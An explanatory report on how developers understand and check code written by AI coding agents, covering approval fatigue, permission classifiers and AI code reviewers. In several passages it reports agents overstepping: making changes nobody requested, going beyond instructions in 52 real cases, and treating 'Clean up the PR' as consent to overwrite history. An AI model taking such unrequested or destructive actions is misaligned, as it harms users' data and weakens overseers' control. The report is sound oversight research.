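Junior programmers can also learn from senior ones. For *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed Adrian Harwood, who runs research software engineering at the University of Manchester. Harwood considers it futile to stop juniors using AI, so his department never gives them a project to do alone. Senior engineers review their pull requests, including the AI-written code, and point out problems the juniors may not yet have the experience to see. This gives juniors practice at judging code even when they did not write it, provided the seniors can still judge code well themselves.

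## Understanding code that nobody on the team wrote

People understand a program if they can explain why its parts are the way they are and predict what will happen when they change one. A senior engineer who is good at judging code can apply that skill to a program they have never seen, but they still have to learn how that program works. For example, they may know what discount rules usually look like, but not that a particular shop's program calculates tax before it applies vouchers, or which files would break if that changed.

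Programmers used to gain much of their understanding of a program by writing it. When an agent writes the code, a team can end up with a working program that no member has ever understood, even if they are all as skilled as before.

### What documents leave out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up as they work, and that the program's text is secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called this knowledge a theory. Having a theory means being able to do something and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is there. They can also see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does, and so where a change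 belongs.

Naur's main example is a compiler. The group that wrote it helped a second group extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated source code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals ignored features the compiler already had, which the documents discussed at length. These proposals were patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

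Naur thought that documents could never fully convey a theory, because no set of rules can spell out which situations count as similar. New programmers have to learn it by working alongside people who already have it. Naur called a program dead once the team that has its theory breaks up, though the program may keep running and producing useful results. People notice only when they need to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. He considered it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and would rather have a new team throw the program away and start again.

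Naur generalised from a few experiences, some second-hand. The compiler case shows that good documents were not enough for one motivated group, but another reader might have found them more useful. The features that the second group overlooked were in the documents, and an AI model can now read all of a program's documents and code much faster than a person can.

### Debt in code and debt in people

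In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) applies Naur's idea to programming with AI. She describes a student team building a product in her entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed technical debt, the problems that messy code and shortcuts cause later. But when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

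Storey calls this cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. Cognitive debt is in people, whereas a reader or a scanning tool can look for technical debt in the code. A program's tidiness doesn't determine its cognitive debt, which can be high if the people who wrote it have left and very low if they still work there. AI could therefore reduce technical debt by cleaning up code and writing tests, while increasing cognitive debt. Each kind of debt also makes the other worse, because people who don't understand a program tend to change it badly, and bad code is harder to understand. Storey adds a third problem, intent debt, which builds up when a team fails to record its goals and reasons.

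*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their current or future work requires. Nobody understands every part of a large program, so a gap in a team's knowledge counts as debt only if the work requires that knowledge. By this definition, a program that never has to change creates hardly any debt. But the debt can suddenly increase without anyone changing the code, if a new requirement affects a part that nobody has had to think about before.

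Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. Some of the writers describe developers who can't explain code they have merged, and one says a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when no one understands the system. These accounts help identify what to look for, but they can't show how common the problem is, and the review deliberately does not count how often each complaint appears. The sources are also not fully independent. Their number peaked in March 2026, the month after a blog post by Storey popularised the term.

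### When nobody can explain the program

Suppose agents have written the online shop's pricing program over three years, and everyone who instructed them has left. The program passes all its tests. The owner now wants to let customers return one item from an order and get back what they paid for it.

One customer used a $20 voucher to buy a $60 coat and a $40 lamp. The owner assumes the voucher reduced both prices in proportion, by $12 and $8, so the refund for the lamp should be $32. But the program took the whole $20 off the coat, which makes the refund $40. The tests missed this because they check only that the customer paid $80 in total. Nobody knows whether a person chose this rule or an agent happened to write it that way.

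If an agent can explain and change the program on demand, the shop may have lost very little. The agent can find the code that exempts lamps from vouchers and list everything that depends on it. Naur's preferred remedy was to start again, which was drastic when it took a team a year. An agent can make that much less work, and Storey now suggests having one reimplement a feature to help the team rebuild its understanding.

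The agent can't recover a reason that nobody put in the code. Perhaps the manufacturer supplies the lamps on condition that the shop never discounts them, and the previous manager agreed to this by phone. A careful agent would say it doesn't know why the exemption exists, but a less careful one might suggest that lamps once had a low profit margin. The owner knows the margin has since improved, so he tells the agent to drop the exemption and spread vouchers over every item. The customer in the example would still pay $80, so the tests still pass. But the shop now breaks its agreement whenever someone uses a voucher on an order that includes a lamp.

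The owner could have caught a mistake about what the program does. If the agent had said that vouchers reduce the price of lamps, he could have placed a test order and seen that they don't. But he couldn't have learned why from a test order. When a team relies on AI explanations, it is most important to record why the program behaves as it does. Here, a single line about the supplier would have been enough.

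A wrong explanation can also outlast the change it was written for. If the agent adds its guess about profit margins to the documents, the next agent may treat it as fact. Storey warns that AI-written explanations can give a team the appearance of understanding, which makes cognitive debt harder to detect. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents her proposed remedy, a prototype in which team members build guided tours that connect users' needs to design decisions, code and tests. AI can suggest stops and flag outdated ones, but people decide what matters and write the story. The demonstration is a tour of the tool itself, so it provides little evidence about whether tours would help a team that already doesn't understand its code.

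Agents may have trouble with such programs too. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) tested four leading agents on tasks that built on earlier code. Their success rate fell by up to 13.1% when agents, rather than people, had written the earlier code. Many of the usual measures of maintainability did not explain the difference. Subtler features, such as how the code checks its input and handles errors, predicted it better. Although 13.1% is the largest drop rather than the typical one, the result is a reason to doubt that agents will always be able to work with code that other agents wrote.

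Long before AI, programmers inherited legacy systems, old programs whose authors had moved on. Naur's compiler decayed even though only people worked on it. Companies keep using such systems, so a program that nobody understands is not necessarily a disaster.

Legacy systems have some advantages over new code from an agent. Someone once understood each part, and may have left notes or still be reachable. The system has usually also run for years, long enough for its users to run into many of its faults. An agent can take just an afternoon to produce a program that nobody understands. However, a team can save every instruction it gave the agent, which may be a better record than most legacy systems have. Agents can also help people read old code, so AI may make some old programs understandable again while adding new ones that nobody understands.

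### How well people know the code they prompted

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people understand code they have just produced with AI. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's own two pieces and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. The same people worked under all three conditions, so differences in general skill can't easily explain the results.

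| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | n/a |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

Participants knew the AI-assisted code less well than their own, but much better than code they had never seen. Prompting an AI and checking its answers evidently taught them something about the code.

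AI saved participants ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds of searching. However, they missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own. The difference hardly matters for a throwaway script, but in code that handles payments, a single missed fault could do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

The advantage of writing by hand may not last. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% for the AI-assisted code. After a year, they may not remember either kind of code. Each exercise was also only one function long, and the assistant was a fairly small model that could not edit files. An agent that builds a whole program leaves its user with much more to understand.

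Balepur and colleagues compared an agent with a chatbot in an experiment with 54 students. The agent users built more accurate games than the chatbot users, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features to their game without the agent. The agent users did slightly better at this because they started from better games, but they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. Good code can apparently make up for poor understanding, at least when the change is small and made straight away.

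### Whether other people can maintain it

Most programmers spend a lot of time on code that someone else wrote. A colleague who takes over a program doesn't directly benefit from the author's memory of writing it, so the main question for them is whether AI-assisted code is harder to understand.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easily developers could extend code that others had written with or without AI. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI and some without. Then 75 other participants each received one of the results at random and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the code written without AI. The times varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with AI-assisted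 code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more to extend. The quality of the finished code did not differ significantly either.

So AI assistance probably did not make the code dramatically harder to extend. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Each program also went through only one further change, while Naur's compiler took ten years to decay.

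*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed real projects for longer, comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a tool that scans code for likely problems rose by 30% and the code's complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high. The complexity score is meant to reflect how hard code is to follow, and rises, for example, when a programmer puts one condition inside another.

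Much of this increase seems to come from the projects having more code. In a separate analysis that accounted for each project's size and pace, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by only 9%. This gives much less reason to worry that AI writes bad code, but a team whose codebase doubles still has twice as much to understand, even if the code is decent.

A follow-up on coding agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), studied 401 projects where agents were the first visible AI tool and 117 that had already used AI editors. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second. Only the first group got much faster, adding 77% more lines on average. But in the second group, complexity was already unusually high two months before the first change by an agent, so agents can't be responsible for all of the increase.

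Written guidance may limit the damage. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) reanalysed 509 of these projects and found a smaller loss of quality in those that stored instructions for AI tools alongside their code. Those projects were also more popular and more active, so they may simply have been better run.

Other results favour the agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from five agents and from people, and found that projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by people. Overall, the agents' code was also less likely than human code to contain signs of security problems. Quality varied between agents, so any single verdict on "AI code" is doubtful.

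*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers change AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and that people make about 83% of the changes. The AI-generated files may need less fixing, but the study could not rule out that few people use the code or that developers find it hard to understand. Storey lists reluctance to change a program as a sign of cognitive debt, so the files may also change less often because developers are afraid to touch them.

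These project studies measure the state of the code, which is closer to technical debt than to cognitive debt. Oertel and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues measured understanding, but only in individuals working on small programs for a few hours. Nobody seems to have measured what Storey describes, a whole team losing its shared understanding over months, and Tavantzis and colleagues still call for researchers to develop and validate ways to measure it. For now, team-level cognitive debt is a plausible idea supported by some good anecdotes.

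A team could start by having several members separately write down what they expect a change to affect before it goes in, then running the program to check. Storey considers surprises in the results a reliable signal of cognitive debt. If the team's predictions were right nine times in ten last year and six times in ten this year, on changes of similar difficulty, its members would have good reason to think they understood their program less well than before, even if it passed every test.

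## How well developers check AI-written code and agent actions

Understanding a program helps people catch its faults only if they check it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. Models were far weaker then, so the experiment is poor evidence about the security of AI-written code today, but it is still a good reason not to judge how well people check code by how confident they are.

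Developers may say they check an AI's work without doing so, or check it and still miss most of the faults. Surveys record only what they say. Records from GitHub or a coding agent can show that someone approved a change or commented on it. Measuring the share of faults that developers catch requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the faults are, and few such experiments exist.

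Code review and action approval also need separate evidence. Suppose the online shop's agent needs an empty database to test the discount fix. It asks to run a command that deletes every order, but the command points at the live database instead of the test copy. If the programmer allows it, the shop loses its orders, and the colleague who later reviews the one-line fix will find nothing wrong with it. The colleague can spend a day on the review, while the programmer had to predict what a command would do, probably while thinking about something else.

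### What developers say they do

In Jahan and colleagues' survey of professionals, 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-written code. When asked how often they verified it, 3.6% said rarely or never, but when asked about their methods, 10.2% chose an option saying they rarely validated the code. The survey also found that 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on AI-written code without proper testing, so many respondents apparently think other people check less than they do.

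Reading the code was the most common method, reported by 78.1% of respondents, while 46% ran automated tests and 32.8% had a colleague review it. Large volumes of code also hamper reading more than the other methods. One interviewee had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of review, had still not opened every file. At 500 lines an hour, reading it all would take 130 hours, or more than three working weeks.

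Scientists who write their own programs seem to check even more informally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 accounts from 2025 in which researchers described one recent task they had used AI for. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The true shares are probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only checks that people mentioned. Running a program mainly shows that it doesn't crash, and a scientist exploring new data often has no known right answer to compare the result with.

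The respondents also rated how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the AI's output. These ratings were not reliably related to the checks they reported, but were more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and how well they thought they could have done the task alone.

Between Vella and Blincoe's two surveys, 40% of the engineers raised their rating of how much time they spent reviewing code when they used AI, and 23% lowered it. Overall, their work shifted from creating code towards checking it. In written comments, one engineer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, secure and easy to maintain. The comments don't show how common either change is, and the surveys took place before most developers used agents.

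In August and September 2026, a study led from North Carolina State University surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how they check AI-written code and agent actions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

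Even so, about half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking at it closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So a manager can infer very little about how a programmer handles an agent's requests from how carefully that programmer reviews code.

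Some of these approvals are surely harmless, since someone who has approved the same safe web search fifty times doesn't need to study it again. The survey covered seven kinds of action. Without close review, 36% of respondents often let agents use the internet or connected tools, and 21% often let them read passwords and other sensitive files.

### What they did while researchers watched

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them do a programming task with an AI assistant. The tasks did not mention security, because the researchers wanted to see who would think of it unprompted.

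One engineer's task was to build the part of a website that lets users edit their profiles. The AI wrote code that took the user's identity from the request instead of from a secure record of who had logged in, so anyone could have changed someone else's profile by putting that person's ID number in the request. The engineer spotted this immediately. Another engineer, working on a different task, asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included one he hadn't thought of.

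Only these two of the 14 caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had problems. All 14 had just discussed security in an interview, which should have made them more alert to it than usual. (The paper inconsistently gives both 12 and 14 as the number of participants who left security out of their first instructions to the AI.)

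The sample was very small, and nobody was going to use the code. One participant said he would not have been satisfied with the same result in his job. Still, several had said they treated the AI like a junior colleague whose work they had to check, but they did not check it consistently. Years of experience did not predict who would catch a problem.

*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that participants with AI focused more on evaluating and verifying results than those without it. The 76 participants, mostly recruited from university courses, labeled recordings of their own screens. But the researchers put people who rarely used AI in the group without it, so the groups may have differed even if neither had used AI. Participants with AI may also have had more to verify, so spending more time on it does not imply that they found more faults.

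### How people review agents' code on GitHub

GitHub's public records cover far more people, but they miss any review that wasn't recorded there. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Most of the rest were reviewed only by another AI.

Many of the projects may review few pull requests of any kind, so a fairer comparison uses only projects that received them from both agents and people. There, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review, compared with 65% of the human ones. Duma and colleagues stress that, among reviewed pull requests, people alone handled only 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human ones. But when their counts of pull requests reviewed by both a person and an AI are added, people took part in reviewing 30% of all the agents' pull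 requests and 31% of all the human ones.

About a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were commands to an AI, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on human changes. People may give such commands after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked how often projects merged agents' pull requests without human review. The share fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human pull requests.

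For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. In the shop, the programmer who wrote a change and the colleague who read it both used to know it. If the programmer now reads the agent's fix and merges it, only the programmer knows it, and only from reading it.

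Individual reviewers may also be getting less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the effort they put into inline comments fell by 22%. Over the same period, approval of human changes in the same projects declined. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that the rise in approvals was linked to a reviewer's own experience rather than the date, so better models probably don't explain it. The pattern held for 65% of reviewers.

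These results can all be true, because more of the agents' changes can get a human review while experienced reviewers look less closely at each one. Reviewers may also approve a higher share of changes because they have learned which jobs an agent does well and stopped giving it the others, not because they have become careless. Other data suggest that reviewers are putting in more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. This fits Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews in firms took longer after agents arrived.

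Agarwal and colleagues also used 3,100 blog posts and forum threads to develop a theory of what causes these trends. Developers often wrote that AI-written code is hard to review because it looks polished, which makes them less alert, and because it has no human author who could explain it. The researchers propose that a team's expertise and how it organises review decide whether agents make review better or worse. That would explain why the averages conflict, but the theory is based on what developers report, and nobody has tested it yet.

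None of these figures measures the share of faults that reviewers catch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) concludes from a manual inspection of 717 pull requests that the decision to merge is not enough to judge even the agent's performance, let alone the reviewer's. Measuring what reviewers miss requires planting faults. Oertel and colleagues did this, and their participants found 80% of the faults in code they had written with AI. But the participants knew the faults were there and had nothing else to do, while most reviewers don't know whether there is anything to find.

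### What people approve while an agent works

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without asking for permission, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

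Many people may well approve requests by reflex, as Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect checker approves 99.9% of requests, and users who refuse 3% are refusing 30 times as many as safety requires. They probably refuse some of those because the agent is going about the task the wrong way, so a user could refuse 3% of requests and still allow every dangerous one.

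When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans than at single requests. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a plan contains 16 decisions and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is:

1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

So people might reject far more plans without being any more attentive. Even then, the plan would have saved them 15 interruptions.

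Experienced users let Claude Code work on its own more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users let it run without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in more than 40%. New users interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report.

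Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, so the change is not trivial. But turns probably last longer when the agent works without approval for each step, which gives users more to interrupt, and even experienced users let nine in ten turns pass without interrupting.

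Watching an agent work helps more with some errors than with others. A programmer can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, but a command that deletes a shop's orders may finish before the programmer has read it. In the North Carolina State survey, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

### The test with 1,053 testers

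Anthropic has also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment made for the study and answered its requests. At some point, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

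Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. The classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. About 17% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The classifier did equally well regardless of session length.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

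| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the classifier allowed it, 110 dangerous commands would get through, compared with 116 with the classifier alone. The human check would catch about one in twenty of the dangerous commands the classifier missed, but a person would have to answer every request.

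The testers added little to what the classifier caught, partly because they caught few commands at all and partly because they mostly caught the same ones. If they had caught the commands the classifier missed at the same rate as commands overall, they would have stopped about 16 of those 116 instead of 6.

A real user would probably add more than that. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas the shop's programmer would be horrified to lose the orders. The programmer also knows what they meant, but a classifier has to infer it. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR" (a pull request)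 as consent to overwrite a project's history.

Fatigue may not fully explain the drop from 17% to 5% either. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, so those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. If so, the study overstates how much less careful any one person becomes over a long session. Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to justify making the automatic mode the default, so an independent replication would be useful. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any of these problems to explain easily.

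Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, though less convincingly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to approve something every few steps will not keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic says that switching from manual approval to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does examine every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

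The study also measured only how testers approved agents' actions. A tester who approves a dangerous command while busy with a task might do much better when reviewing a code change separately. The 13.6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of faults that reviewers catch in agents' code.

### Whether it makes sense to click through

It would be easy to call the testers careless. But nearly all of an agent's requests are safe, and reading them takes time. Let p be the chance that a request is dangerous, c the chance that reading it reveals the danger, H the cost of the harm and t the time it takes to read. Reading is worthwhile if:

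p × c × H > t

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, reading a request takes 20 seconds, and a careful reader always notices the danger. Reading every request is then worthwhile only if the harm would be worse than losing about 5.6 hours of work. A programmer is right to approve requests without reading them if the agent can at worst ruin a file that takes ten minutes to restore, but should read them if it can delete the shop's orders. For someone who spends the same 20 seconds but catches only 13.6% of dangers, the threshold rises to about 41 hours. People who are bad at checking therefore have less reason to do it, and with less practice they are unlikely to get better.

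*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes a similar view of code, arguing that an agent's approval is enough for most changes and that requiring more is a waste. But a code change is probably much more likely to contain a fault than a command is to be dangerous, so developers who read code changes should find a problem sooner than those who read commands.

The North Carolina State survey suggests that many developers don't check more when the stakes are higher, which they would do if they were making a calculation like this. For six of the seven kinds of action, the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much freedom people gave an agent, while differences between activities accounted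 for 2%.

Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more carefully either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many incidents they heard about and how often they approved actions without close review. The lack of close review looks more like habit than a judgment about risk, although developers in high-stakes jobs may have other safeguards, such as a separate copy of the system for the agent to work on.

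The calculation also becomes less reassuring as agents improve and people use them more. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one comes up every ten days on average. A better agent makes 1,000 requests a day, of which one in 5,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one comes up every five days. Each request is a fifth as likely to be dangerous, so a programmer may sensibly pay less attention to each, even though dangerous requests come up twice as often. They also get less practice at recognising a dangerous request among the harmless ones, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost practice when the automatic controls worked well.

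### What might work better than more vigilance

One option is to ask people for fewer but more important decisions. Of the 20 developers whom Jahan and colleagues interviewed, 11 reviewed or refined an AI's plan before letting it write code. One repeatedly checked the plan for missing requirements and wrong assumptions, and handed over the work only when the plan was final. In the shop, a plan might include the sentence "Empty the orders database before testing", which would be easier to question than the same instruction in the middle of a long command.

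An agent may not keep to a plan, even a good one. All 20 interviewees had seen AI make changes they had not requested. Nine limited which files or parts of the program it could change, and some gave it small tasks so that the code would be short enough to read. Developers can therefore approve fewer steps while the agent works and also keep the final code changes smaller.

Another option is to sort actions by risk, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest, so that safe ones run automatically, risky ones need approval and a few can never run. An automatic filter could do most of the sorting. The earlier version of Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and 83% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped. If 10 requests in 10,000 are dangerous, a filter with those rates would stop about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones, and let the other 2 run without anyone seeing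 them. A person would then review 48 requests instead of 10,000, and would have much more reason to pay attention because one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000.

Showing people what an action will change may also help. Developers who said they inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. These developers may just be more careful, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that future studies test whether previews improve decisions.

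The least demanding remedy is to limit the damage a mistake can do, which lowers H. If the shop copies its database every hour and an agent deletes the orders, the shop loses at most an hour of them, plus the time it takes to restore the rest. If the agent has no password for the live database, it can't delete them at all. Willison now favours this second approach and wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. The North Carolina State survey asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, and 59% of those who answered the question wanted agents with firmer limits, more visible actions or mistakes that are easier to undo.

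Developers can undo a mistake only after someone notices it. The shop's owner would notice the missing orders within minutes. If the agent had instead rounded every discount down to the nearest dollar, customers might pay slightly too much for months. The programmer could restore the old code in seconds, but the shop would still have to work out whom to refund and how much. A record of what the agent did would help with that, but only 20% of the developers in the survey said they kept or checked one.

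## Checking AI work with other AI, tests and proofs

If people can't keep up with the code agents write, perhaps machines can check it for them. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, a classifier caught far more of them than the human testers did. If machines can do all the checking, it matters much less that people lose skills or approve things by reflex.

How well automated checking works depends on what the code is checked against. An AI reviewer checks it against the request and whatever the AI learned in training about good code. A test checks it against the right answer for one particular case. A formal proof checks it against an exact statement of what the program must do in every case, which someone has to write first.

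### Review by another model

Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer on old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. The company's checks at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would have been a real improvement. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, though. Anthropic also says its engineers wrote the code in question, whereas Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the reviewer increasingly checks work by a model much like itself.

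Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a recheck of the results. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Across all settings, they accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Even at the best setting, they accepted 45% of the wrong changes.

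A reviewer like this is still useful. About 17% of agents' Django changes that pass the usual tests fail the stricter ones. If a reviewer accepts 45% of these wrong changes and rejects 9% of the correct ones, only about 9% of the changes it accepts will be wrong. The largest model averaged about 9 cents per review across its settings, so this is a cheap way to stop more than half of the wrong changes. The reviewers may also have been more accurate than these rates suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

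In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) got worse results when they asked ten models to judge finished code, half of it correct and half wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Both studies used hard cases, since the wrong code had already passed some tests or an agent had submitted it as finished. AI reviewers would presumably catch more of the mistakes in a rough draft, but a finished change usually has few easy mistakes left when it reaches a reviewer.

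### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

A team whose AI reviewer misses 20% of faults might add a second reviewer that also misses 20%. The pair will miss as few as 4% of faults (20% of 20%) only if the faults that the first reviewer misses are no harder than average for the second.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a similar assumption about programmers. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a critical program and using the majority's answer, hoping that the versions would rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, without discussing it with each other. They ran every version on a million random tests and compared the answers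 with those of a program they trusted.

The students' programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests and one from California failed 936. By chance they should have had less than one failure in common, but the California program failed every test that the Virginia program failed.

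Several of the students had independently made the same subtle mistakes, such as forgetting one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same error.

Let p be the chance that each of two checkers misses a fault, and r the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the misses are unrelated, and if r is 1, both checkers miss exactly the same faults. Then:

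P(both miss) = p² + r · p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both miss if they are independent. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. (In statistics, p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no event, and multiplying it by the correlation gives the covariance, which measures how much more often the two misses coincide than they would by chance.)

With p = 0.2, the pair misses 4% of faults if r is 0. If r is 0.5, it misses 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many. The second reviewer still catches 80% of all faults, but only 40% of those the first one missed.

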